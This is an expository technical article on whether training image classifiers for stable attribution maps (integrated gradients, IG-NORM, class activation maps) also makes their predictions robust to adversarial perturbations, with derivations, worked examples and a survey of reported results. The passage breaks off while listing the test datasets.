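# Prediction robustness as a side effect of training for stable attributions

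## What are attribution maps, and how are they attacked?

An attribution map gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score for how much that feature contributed to the model's output. In an image classifier the features are pixels, and researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the picture. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call such scores one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and their users. A doctor might use a map to find which part of a tissue slide led a model to label it "malignant", and take the next biopsy there.

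Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that an attacker can drastically change attribution maps without changing the predicted label, using changes to the image too small for a person to notice. Other researchers then trained classifiers to keep their maps stable, and some reported that the labels also became harder to attack. If stability does bring that protection, developers who train for trustworthy explanations also get some security.

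### Class scores and loss

An image classifier takes an image $x$, a list of $d$ pixel values, and computes a score, or logit, for each of its $k$ classes, written $f_1(x), \dots, f_k(x)$. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss, $\ell(x, y; \theta)$, where $y$ is the true label and $\theta$ are the network's weights. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training repeatedly adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss on many images, while an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes the image $x$.

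### From the input gradient to integrated gradients

The simplest attribution map is the input gradient, which gives, for each pixel $i$, the rate $\partial f_c / \partial x_i$ at which the score of the predicted class $c$ rises with the pixel's value. Many papers take its absolute value and call the result a saliency map. In a linear model the gradient is the list of coefficients, which makes it a natural first choice, but in a deep network it can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $F(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient map assigns $x$ an attribution of zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1.

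Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), adds up the gradients along a path. The path is the straight line from a baseline $b$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal (for images, usually an all-black picture), to the actual input $x$. Pixel $i$ receives the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; b) = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $F$ is the output under study, such as a class score. In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough. In the one-variable example the gradient is 1 on the first half of the way from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is one half, the distance is 2, and the product is 1, which is exactly the rise in output.

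The match holds for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores add up to the change in output between baseline and input:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{IG}_i(x; b) = F(x) - F(b).$$

Integrated Gradients (IG) satisfies completeness, meaning that its scores sum to the change in output between the baseline and the input. For example, let $F(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Along the line between them, $x_1$ is the smaller value, so IG gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, which sum to the output's increase of 1. Completeness fixes only the total. Individual scores can be negative, so a map may contain large entries that cancel out and sum to a tiny change in output.

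### Attacking the label and attacking the map

Both kinds of attack add a perturbation $\delta$ to the image under a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change that the attacker may make to any one pixel. The notation for this limit is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. On the usual scale from 0 to 255 a common budget is 8, about 3% of the range. In the standard set-up the attacker also knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients. An attack on the label then looks for

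$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell(x + \delta, y; \theta),$$

the perturbation that makes the classifier as wrong as possible about the true label. An attribution attack looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; D\big(I(x), I(x + \delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_j f_j(x + \delta) = \arg\max_j f_j(x),$$

where $I$ is the attribution map and $D$ measures how far two maps differ. The side condition says that the predicted label must stay put. A perturbation that flips the label is therefore a success for the one attacker and worthless to the other.

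The standard way to attack the label is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack. Its update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \ell(x^t, y; \theta))\big).$$

At each step, PGD computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only its sign at each pixel, and moves every pixel by a small amount $\eta$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss will do much better. PGD is still a search, so its failure to find a harmful perturbation does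 not prove that none exists.

Ghorbani and colleagues built their attribution attack on the same pattern, but used the gradient of $D$ in place of the gradient of the loss. They first rescaled every map so that its scores sum to one, because only the relative importance of pixels matters. They tried several versions of $D$. The top-k attack lowers the total score of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest at the start. The mass-center attack moves the map's center of mass as far as possible. The targeted attack increases the importance of a region the attacker chose. After 300 steps, the attack returns the image, from any step, that has the most altered map among those that kept the label.

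$D$ depends on a gradient, so its own gradient involves second derivatives. This is an obstacle because most image networks of the period used the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, which is made of straight pieces and so has a second derivative of zero nearly everywhere. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve close to it, while they searched for the perturbation, and then checked the result on the original network.

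In a photograph that the network correctly labeled as a trailer truck, the targeted attack shifted the highlighted region to a cloud above the truck. Across 512 ImageNet photographs, even random noise with a budget of 8 left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels in the top 1,000, and the optimized attacks displaced far more. IG was the hardest method to disturb.

Ghorbani and colleagues trace this fragility to curvature. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient map by roughly $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the class score. A linear score has no curvature, so its gradient map never changes, but a small perturbation can still flip a linear classifier's label. A stable map therefore does not guarantee a robust label. For deep networks, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between attacks on the map and attacks on the label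 for 1,000 small photographs, and found that the two tend to push in different directions. They add that the map is correct both before and after the attack, because the network's sensitivity has itself changed. The network is therefore what needs repair, and training is the natural place to do it.

Later papers vary the condition that an attack must leave the predicted label unchanged. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) also requires the label to be correct. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) replaces the hard condition with a subtracted penalty that grows as the model's log-probabilities change. Map stability scores from different papers therefore do not always measure the same thing.

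### Scoring predictions and maps

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and PGD with a budget of 8 makes it mislabel 50 of those 90, its clean accuracy is 90% and its adversarial accuracy is 40%. Adversarial accuracy means little without the name of the attack, because a weaker attack on the same classifier would give a higher figure.

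The usual measures of how much an attack changes an attribution map compare pixel rankings. One of them, top-k intersection, is the share of the $k$ highest-scored pixels that remain in the top $k$ after the attack. For example, five pixels might rank A, B, C, D, E from most to least important before an attack and C, A, B, E, D after it. With $k = 2$, the top pixels change from A and B to C and A, so the intersection is 50%. With $k = 3$ it is 100%, since A, B and C are the top three both times.

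Kendall's rank correlation uses the whole ranking. The five pixels form ten pairs, and the attack has reversed the order of three (A and C, B and C, D and E) and kept the other seven, so the correlation is $(7 - 3)/10 = 0.4$. Identical rankings score 1, a complete reversal scores −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. Ghorbani and colleagues had used Spearman's rank correlation. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) switched to Kendall's because Spearman's was often high for maps that looked different.

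Neither measure changes unless the order of the scores changes. Suppose five pixels have scores of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Raising the first score by 5 leaves the ranking intact and the correlation at 1. Lowering it by 5 changes the scores by the same total amount, but the pixel drops to third place and the correlation falls to 0.6. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) uses this point to criticize training methods that penalize the distance between maps but are evaluated by rank correlation. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) repeats the criticism that the measures can also be too harsh, since a highlight that shifts by one pixel can leave the two top-$k$ sets with no overlap while a viewer sees almost the same picture.

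A map can score high on these measures and still be wrong. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) notes that even a very stable map can point to a misleading region. Stability is also desirable only while the predicted label stays the same. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) argue in *Robust Explainability* that the map should change when an attack flips the label.

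### Training against each attack

Adversarial training builds the label attack into the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x + \delta, y; \theta) \Big].$$

For each batch of images, a program first runs PGD against the current network to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. It runs PGD again on the next batch, using the updated network.

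Attribution-robust training keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for the largest change in the map that a perturbation within the budget can cause. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, give the general form, which in the notation used here is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)} \Big[ \ell(x, y; \theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(I(x), I(x + \delta)\big) \Big].$$

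The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes an unstable map. Chen and colleagues found that training fails to converge when $\lambda$ is too large and that maps stay fragile when it is too small. $D$ has to be a smooth stand-in for rank measures, which jump from one value to the next and have no useful gradient. Ivankay and colleagues chose one based on the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two maps.

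In IG-NORM, Chen and colleagues set the function $F$ to the loss instead of the usual class score, and use the clean image as the baseline instead of a black one. IG then distributes the change in loss between the clean and the perturbed image over the pixels, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of those scores. By completeness, the scores add up to the rise in loss that PGD is designed to produce in a label attack, so the penalty is at least as large as that rise.

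Some objectives, such as Chen and colleagues' IG-SUM-NORM, also move the ordinary loss inside the maximum, so the network trains on perturbed images while being penalized for unstable maps. Ivankay and colleagues point out that with $\lambda = 0$ this joint form is adversarial training. Robust predictions are much less surprising after such training than after training with the map penalty alone.

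### The reported side effect

Chen and colleagues reported that classifiers trained for stable maps resisted label attacks far better than ordinary classifiers, and about as well as adversarially trained ones, sometimes better. Singh and colleagues, who trained classifiers so that the gradient map resembles the image, also claimed resistance to label attacks comparable to that of adversarial training. Ivankay and colleagues compared a map penalty alone with the joint objective and concluded that robust predictions make maps more stable, but that stable maps make predictions more robust only to a limited extent.

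## Why would a stable attribution map protect the prediction?

A stable attribution map should protect the prediction because of completeness, which means that the scores add up to the change in the model's output. If no perturbation within the budget can change the scores much, none can change the output much either. This argument depends on choosing the right output and the right measure of change, and papers that train for stable maps differ on both. Some definitions of stability guarantee by algebra alone that the label won't change, but under others a small perturbation can change the label even when the map is perfectly stable.

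### Adversarial training as a weak form of attribution training

IG-NORM is one case of a more general objective that Chen and colleagues propose. Write $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x \to x')$ for the list of scores that IG gives the pixels for the change in loss between the clean image $x$ and a perturbed image $x'$. The objective for one image is

$$\ell(x, y; \theta) + \lambda \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} s\big(\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x \to x')\big),$$

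where $s$ is a "size function" that turns the list into a single number. What the training achieves depends heavily on the choice of $s$.

Suppose $s$ is the plain sum and $\lambda = 1$. By completeness the sum equals $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$, leaving out $y$ and $\theta$ for brevity, so the objective becomes

$$\ell(x) + \max_{x'} \big[\ell(x') - \ell(x)\big] = \max_{x'} \ell(x').$$

The clean loss does not depend on $x'$, so it drops out, leaving exactly the objective of adversarial training. The argument does not require a straight path. Sundararajan and colleagues note that adding up gradients along any smooth path from baseline to input gives a complete map, and Chen and colleagues extend the result to scores for the neurons of a hidden layer.

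For a weight $\lambda$ other than 1, the same algebra gives $(1 - \lambda)\,\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{x'} \ell(x')$, a mixture of clean and adversarial loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on an equal mixture of the two, with a one-step attack in place of the full maximum. Their training can be seen as attribution regularization, though no one described it that way until five years later.

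The sum of the scores is a weak measure of their size, because positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose a perturbation raises the loss by 0.1, and IG gives one pixel a score of 2.1 and another a score of −2.0. Adversarial training penalizes the network by only 0.1, even though the map has gained two large entries.

The 1-norm that IG-NORM uses, the sum of the absolute values, comes to 4.1 in the example. Since a sum can never exceed the sum of its absolute values,

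$$\ell(x') - \ell(x) \;\le\; \big|\ell(x') - \ell(x)\big| \;\le\; \big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x \to x')\big\|_1 .$$

The middle term can also be used as a penalty. Chen and colleagues obtain it by treating the loss as the "hidden layer" that receives the attribution, and it penalizes a fall in loss as well as a rise. The right-hand term is the penalty in IG-NORM, so with $\lambda = 1$ the IG-NORM objective is never smaller than the adversarial loss.

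A cross-entropy loss below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, means the true label has a probability above one half, so the model predicts that label. If the IG-NORM objective for an image is below $\ln 2$, the model is guaranteed to label it correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

In practice, training falls short of the guarantee. Chen and colleagues estimate the maximum with PGD, which can miss the worst perturbation, so their estimate may be too low. The penalty also stayed large. When training stopped on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the ordinary loss was about 1 and the penalty was 10 to 20. If these figures are averages per image, the objective was far above 0.69. Chen and colleagues suspect that the second derivatives in the penalty are numerically unstable in deep networks, or that the architecture is unsuited to stable maps. For their flower photographs they also set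 $\lambda$ to 0.1, so the penalty term caps only a tenth of the possible rise in loss. The inequality therefore gives a reason to expect robust labels from this kind of training, but it does not certify the trained networks.

### A single gradient in place of the whole path

To approximate the IG integral, Chen and colleagues added up gradients from 50 segments of the path when they updated the weights and 10 or fewer inside the attack, where every extra segment costs time. The crudest version has one segment, and uses only the gradient at the clean image. Pixel $i$ then scores $(x'_i - x_i)\,\partial \ell / \partial x_i$. Under a per-pixel budget the largest possible 1-norm comes from moving every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, so the objective turns into

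$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\epsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\big\|_1 ,$$

which is a penalty on the size of the input gradient. Drucker and LeCun proposed this kind of training in 1992, long before attribution maps for deep networks. Chen and colleagues also derive the versions that go with other ways of measuring the budget.

With one segment, the sum and the 1-norm give the same penalty. To raise the sum, an attacker moves each pixel in the direction of its gradient's sign, so every contribution is positive and none cancel. That perturbation, $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \ell)$, is the fast gradient sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Any difference between adversarial training and IG-NORM therefore comes from how the loss curves between $x$ and $x'$.

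The approximation takes little compute because it uses only the gradient at the clean image, so it can miss large increases in the loss nearby. For example, a loss might stay flat until one pixel has moved by 0.05 and then climb with a slope of 20. The gradient at the clean image is zero, so the penalty is zero, but an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can raise the loss by 1. A small gradient at the training images therefore does not guarantee a small adversarial loss.

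### One-layer networks

For the simplest classifiers, the strict and weak measures are equal even without the approximation. Chen and colleagues consider two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and a loss of the form $g(-y\, w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $g$ is a smooth, convex function that never decreases. Logistic regression is an example, with $g(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$.

Write $z = -y\, w \cdot x$, and let a perturbation $\Delta$ change it by $\delta = -y\, w \cdot \Delta$. The gradient of the loss always points along $w$, so IG gives each pixel a share of the rise in loss in proportion to $w_i \Delta_i$. Adding up absolute values gives

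$$\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}\big\|_1 = \frac{g(z + \delta) - g(z)}{\delta}\; \sum_i |w_i \Delta_i| .$$

The fraction is the slope of a chord of $g$. Because $g$ is convex, the slope grows with $\delta$, so the attacker wants $\delta$ as large as possible. The sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full budget. Choosing $\Delta_i = -y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$ achieves both at once and makes $\delta$ equal to $\epsilon \|w\|_1$. The chord slope times the sum is then just $g(z + \epsilon\|w\|_1) - g(z)$, and adding the clean loss leaves

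$$g\big(-y\, w \cdot x + \epsilon \|w\|_1\big).$$

This is also the loss under the worst perturbation of the label, so the two kinds of training are the same for $\lambda = 1$. This is because every pixel increases the loss at the worst $\Delta$, so no contributions cancel in the sum.

Goodfellow and colleagues had derived the same worst-case loss for logistic regression and pointed out how it differs from an ordinary penalty on large weights. The term $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ sits inside $g$, which flattens out once the classifier is confident enough, so the pressure to shrink the weights fades when $y\, w \cdot x$ is well above $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. A penalty added outside the loss would keep pushing the weights toward zero even then.

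### From a class score to a label

The map that a user looks at usually explains a class score and not the loss. For such maps Singh and colleagues give a short bound. Let $A_c(x)$ be a complete map for the score of class $c$, computed with the same baseline for every image. The baseline's own score then cancels when two maps are compared, and

$$\big|f_c(x) - f_c(x')\big| = \Big|\sum_i \big(A_c(x)_i - A_c(x')_i\big)\Big| \le \big\|A_c(x) - A_c(x')\big\|_1 .$$

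If the scores of 10,000 pixels each move by at most 0.0001, the class score moves by at most 1.

However, the predicted label depends on how the classes' scores compare, so a bound on a single class's score is not enough to protect it. Suppose the true class scores 5 and the next-highest class scores 2. An attacker can change the prediction by raising the second score from 2 to 6, even if the true class's score and attribution map stay exactly the same.

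Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, noticed this in a photograph of a monkey that an attack made a network label as a fish. The attack had weakened the map for "monkey" and strengthened the map for "fish". They therefore measure the change in both maps and take the average:

$$\mathcal{D}(x, x') = \tfrac12 \Big( \big\|A_y(x) - A_y(x')\big\|_1 + \big\|A_{y'}(x) - A_{y'}(x')\big\|_1 \Big),$$

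where $y$ is the label before the attack and $y'$ the label after it. Their Proposition 1 is that every successful attack satisfies

$$\mathcal{D}(x, x') \ge \tfrac12 \big(f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big).$$

The quantity in brackets is the classification margin. The proof takes three steps. By the single-class bound, the fall in the true class's score, $f_y(x) - f_y(x')$, is at most the change in its map, and the rise in the rival's score, $f_{y'}(x') - f_{y'}(x)$, is at most the change in the rival's map. Adding the two inequalities and regrouping gives

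$$\big[f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big] + \big[f_{y'}(x') - f_y(x')\big] \le 2\,\mathcal{D}(x, x').$$

The label has changed to $y'$, so the second bracket cannot be negative. Dropping it leaves the claim.

With scores of 5 and 2 the margin is 3, so the two maps must change by at least 3 in total, or 1.5 on average, before the label can flip. This holds whether the attacker moves both scores to 3.5 or leaves the true class alone and raises the rival by 3. If $\mathcal{D}$ stays below 1.5 for every perturbed image in the budget, none of them can change the label to that rival. The bound does not depend on the perturbation's size, so even with a larger budget, an attacker must change the maps by an average of at least half the margin to flip the label.

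Boopathy and colleagues tested this by searching for perturbations that flip the label to a chosen class while disturbing the maps as little as possible. Most of their experiments use class activation maps, which score regions of the image. Each map is a weighted average of the patterns in the network's last convolutional layer, and its entries add up to the class score, so the maps are complete by construction. As the perturbation budget grew, the least disturbance the attacker needed fell three to four times as steeply when only the true class's map counted as when both classes' maps did. This held on MNIST and on two sets of photographs. The slopes were much closer together with IG maps. On the monkey photograph, the attack that hid the change in the "monkey" map altered the "fish" map more than an ordinary PGD attack did.

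The bound is also fairly tight. On a small MNIST network, the median disturbance was 9.82 and the median bound was 8.11. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the medians were 4.36 and 3.54. An attack that flips the label thus disturbs the maps by little more than the minimum in the proposition, so the proposition constrains attacks in practice.

A developer who wants to train against $\mathcal{D}$ does not know which class an attacker will aim for, so Boopathy and colleagues replace the rival's term with a sum over all the wrong classes, weighting each class by the probability the network gives it on the perturbed image. This loosens the guarantee somewhat. If the winning rival has a probability of one half, the penalty in the example above need only reach 0.75, while the exact measure would have to reach 1.5. Boopathy and colleagues also found that training on the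 true class's map alone protected labels much less.

### One map for the margin

One map is enough if it is the IG map of the margin, $F = f_y - f_{y'}$. Sundararajan and colleagues show that IG is linear, so this map is the difference between the maps for $f_y$ and $f_{y'}$. The label can change to $y'$ only if $F$ falls from 3 to 0 or below, and by completeness the IG map of $F$ must then change by at least 3 in 1-norm.

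A network can meet a bound on this single map more easily than a bound on both class maps. For example, a perturbation that brightens the picture might raise both class scores by 4 and change their maps identically. The two maps together then change by at least 8, which exceeds the margin of 3, so Boopathy and colleagues' condition fails. But the map of the margin does not change, so the label stays the same.

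This also explains why Chen and colleagues need only one map. Cross-entropy depends on the scores of all classes, so a rise in any rival class's score raises the loss. Unlike a map of the predicted class's score, a map of the loss can therefore protect the label on its own.

### Where the guarantee stops

Both guarantees cover every input within the budget around a single image. Training checks only the perturbations that its attack finds on training images, and papers usually report an average over test images. The maps can change by 1 on average and still change by 4 on a given image.

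A label's protection depends on how much the maps change relative to the margin. Dividing all of a network's class scores by ten shrinks the entries of its maps, and every change in them, by the same factor, so a penalty on the 1-norm falls by 90%. But the margin also falls from 3 to 0.3, and the same perturbations flip the same labels. A small change in the maps may therefore only mean that the scores are small. The classification loss counteracts this shrinking during training, but comparing raw 1-norm changes between two finished networks can still be misleading.

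A more serious problem is that a map can keep its ranking while its values shrink enough to change the label. Consider a complete map with three pixels that score 4, 3 and 1, for a class score of 8, while the best rival scores 5. A perturbation halves every entry, to 2, 1.5 and 0.5. The class score drops to 4 and the label flips. The ranking is unchanged, so Kendall's correlation is 1 and the top-$k$ intersection is 100%. The angle between the two maps is zero, and the Pearson correlation, which Ivankay and colleagues use in their penalty, is also 1. Their map penalty would therefore be zero for this perturbation, and the protection would come from the loss term in their joint objective.

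Attribution attacks must also keep the predicted label unchanged. Boopathy and colleagues observe that their two-class measure then reduces to a one-class measure, because the label is the same before and after the attack. A stability score obtained this way describes the predicted class's map only at inputs where the label did not change, so it gives no direct information about the inputs that someone attacking the label would choose.

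Restricting the comparison to label-preserving inputs would do less damage if researchers measured the maps of both the true class and its rival. Suppose a perturbed image within the budget has a different label from the clean image. The straight line between the two images lies entirely within the budget, and just before the label changes, the true class and some rival are almost tied. The image at that point still has the original label, but by completeness the two maps together have already changed by almost the full margin. Keeping their combined change well below the margin at every label-preserving input would therefore still rule out a flip. Limiting changes in the predicted class's map alone would not, because the rival's score can rise to a tie without changing that map.

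### A perfectly stable map with a fragile label

A linear classifier can have stable attributions without having robust predictions. Let $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where the sign of $f(x)$ determines which of two classes is predicted. Suppose there are 784 features, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The clean image scores 0.5, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

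The gradient map is $w$ for every image, so it is perfectly stable by every measure. Assuming that no pixel leaves its permitted range, an attacker can lower each pixel with a positive weight and raise each pixel with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change reduces the score by $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$. Over 784 pixels the total reduction is 0.784, so the score falls from 0.5 to −0.284 and the label flips.

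This is Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples. With $n$ features and an average weight of size $m$, an attacker who changes each feature by $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of features even when each change is too small to notice. They tested this on a logistic regression that told threes from sevens in MNIST. Its score has the same gradient map on clean and attacked images, yet its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under their attack with a budget of 0.25.

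The IG map of the score does change under the attack. With a black baseline, pixel $i$ has attribution $w_i x_i$. The perturbation lowers each attribution by 0.001, so the 1-norm of the change is 0.784, equal to the drop in the class score. If this norm stayed below 0.5 for every perturbation within the budget, none of them could change the predicted label. Protecting the label here would require reducing $\|w\|_1$ from 7.84 to below 5 or raising the clean score.

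But even the IG map counts as stable by the usual measures. Every entry falls by the same 0.001, so the order of the signed scores does not change. Kendall's correlation and the Pearson correlation between the two maps are both exactly 1, even though the map is complete and the label flips. Ranking by absolute value, as Ghorbani and colleagues do, would reorder some pixels, since a small positive entry can become a negative one of larger magnitude.

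Adding a nonlinearity does not necessarily help. Ghorbani and colleagues describe the score $S = g(w \cdot x)$ as the simplest model whose map an attacker can disturb. They calculate that a perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient entry of each pixel by a relative amount of

$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)} .$$

This factor does not depend on $i$, so every entry grows or shrinks in the same proportion, and the ranking does not change as long as $g'$ stays positive. If we rescale the scores to add up to one, as Ghorbani and colleagues do for their attacks, the map does not change either. The model is vulnerable only in the raw size of its scores, which matters for the label but is lost in rescaling.

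### Slope, curvature and alignment

Deep networks are not linear, but the example carries over to them through a second-order approximation. For a small perturbation,

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} H \delta ,$$

where $H$ is again the Hessian. A stable gradient map means small curvature, which makes the last term small. The middle term remains, and an attacker can make it as large as $\epsilon \|\nabla f(x)\|_1$. A network with low curvature and steep slopes behaves like the linear classifier: it has a steady map and a fragile label. Low curvature does help someone who wants to know how robust the label is, because the gradient at the clean image then gives an accurate estimate of the possible damage.

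Recent work by Mehrpanah and colleagues still defines stability through curvature, measured by the largest eigenvalue of $H$ for the negative log-probability of a class. They prove that a larger learning rate leads to a smaller expected eigenvalue, under assumptions about how training converges. Using the log-probability as the output makes the linear classifier slightly curved. If its score is the log-odds of the two classes, the eigenvalue is at most a quarter of $\|w\|_2^2$, or about 0.02. With so little curvature, the attack works just as before. A smaller eigenvalue is thus evidence of a steadier gradient map, but it does not determine the size of the slope.

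Singh and colleagues, who train the gradient map to resemble the image, measure the resemblance with the cosine of the angle between the two. The single-class bound above does not apply to their maps, because gradient maps are not complete. A separate argument does, at least for a linear classifier with no constant term. Its Euclidean distance from $x$ to the boundary between the classes is

$$\frac{w \cdot x}{\|w\|_2} = \|x\|_2 \cos(w, x),$$

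so for a given image, better alignment means a longer way to the boundary. In the example the distance is $0.5 / 0.28$, about 1.8. The attacker's perturbation has a Euclidean length of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ and points straight at the boundary, so it crosses.

Singh and colleagues also prove that the gradient map can change by at most twice the largest distance between gradient and image within the perturbation budget, plus a term for the budget itself. Aligning the gradient with the image can therefore both stabilize the map and move the decision boundary farther away. In that case, stable maps and robust labels share a cause, and the map's stability need not be what protects the prediction. Ivankay and colleagues object that the link between alignment and robustness holds strictly only where the network is locally linear. Another limit is that the training loss uses the cosine, while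 the bound on the map uses plain distance.

### Which definitions are enough

"Stable" has a different meaning in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025). There, an explanation selects a set of features, and it is stable if adding a few more features to the selection never or rarely changes the prediction. This describes how the prediction behaves when most features are masked out, not when all the pixels change slightly at once. Conversely, a classifier with robust labels need not have robust explanations, according to *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024).

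Any one of these conditions guarantees the label of a correctly classified image, provided that it holds at every input in the budget:

- The clean cross-entropy loss plus the 1-norm of the IG scores for the change in loss stays below $\ln 2$.
- For every rival class, the 1-norm changes in the complete maps of the true class and of the rival add up to less than the margin between them.
- For every rival class, the IG map of the margin changes by less than the margin in 1-norm.

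None of these guarantees it:

- The complete map of the predicted class alone changes little in 1-norm. This caps the fall in that class's score and leaves the rivals free to rise.
- Kendall's correlation, top-$k$ intersection, cosine similarity or Pearson correlation between the maps stays high, even at 1.
- The gradient map hardly changes, or the curvature of the score is small.
- The gradient of the loss is small at the clean image, with no condition on the rest of the budget.
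- The gradient points in the direction of the image, except in a linear classifier with no constant term, where the angle and the length of the image together fix the distance to the boundary.
- The prediction survives the addition of further features to the explanation.

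## Which training methods reported robust predictions, and how robust?

In 2019 and 2020, several groups trained image classifiers for stable attribution maps and also measured their accuracy under attack. On most datasets, ordinary classifiers lost all or nearly all of their accuracy, while these kept far more. But at the perturbation budget used in training, most were a few percentage points less accurate than adversarially trained classifiers. They were more accurate on a small set of flower photographs, in one group's CIFAR-10 experiments, and against perturbations larger than those used in training.

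Like adversarial training, all of these methods alternate between an attack step, which searches for a harmful perturbed image, and a gradient step, which updates the weights. They differ in what the attack maximizes and in whether the classifier learns to label the perturbed image or only the clean one. The second difference affects how to read the scores, because learning to label perturbed images is itself a form of adversarial training.

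### IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM

IG-NORM, from Chen and colleagues, adds to the clean loss the largest 1-norm that the IG scores for the change in loss can reach within the budget. IG-SUM-NORM moves the loss inside the maximum as well:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\{ \ell(x') + \beta \, \|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x \to x')\|_1 \big\} \Big].$$

IG-NORM trains a classifier to predict labels from clean images, while IG-SUM-NORM trains it to predict them from perturbed ones. Without its $\beta$ term, IG-SUM-NORM is adversarial training, and Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to only 0.1 on three of their four datasets.

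In the attack step, PGD starts from a random point within the budget and moves the image to raise the quantity inside the maximum. In the gradient step, the program holds that perturbed image fixed and updates the weights to lower the whole objective. Both steps need the IG scores, which the program approximates with a sum over $m$ segments of the path:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx \frac{x'_i - x_i}{m} \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial \ell\big(x + \tfrac{k}{m}(x'-x)\big)}{\partial x_i} .$$

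This sum takes the gradient at the start of each segment, so it comes out too low when the loss steepens along the way. For example, if the loss rises from 0 to 1 with the square of the distance traveled, the sum is 0.98 with 50 segments and 0.80 with 5. The weight update used 50 segments, while the attack step used 10 for gray images and 5 for color photographs, so the attack step had a coarser estimate of the penalty.

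Both steps also need second derivatives, because the scores are computed from gradients. One attack on an MNIST digit takes 40 PGD steps with 10 gradients each, and the program has to differentiate through all 400 gradients.

The penalty was still large when training stopped, and Chen and colleagues found that gradient descent became very unstable as networks got deeper. On traffic signs, they started IG-NORM at a learning rate of one millionth, 1,000 times lower than the rate they used for adversarial training. Their scores therefore come from networks that only partly met the training objective.

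They tested on four datasets:

- MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.
- Fashion-MNIST, which has small gray pictures of clothing in place of digits, with a budget of 0.1.
- GTSRB, photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03.
- Flower, photographs of 17 kinds of flower, also with a budget of 8/255.

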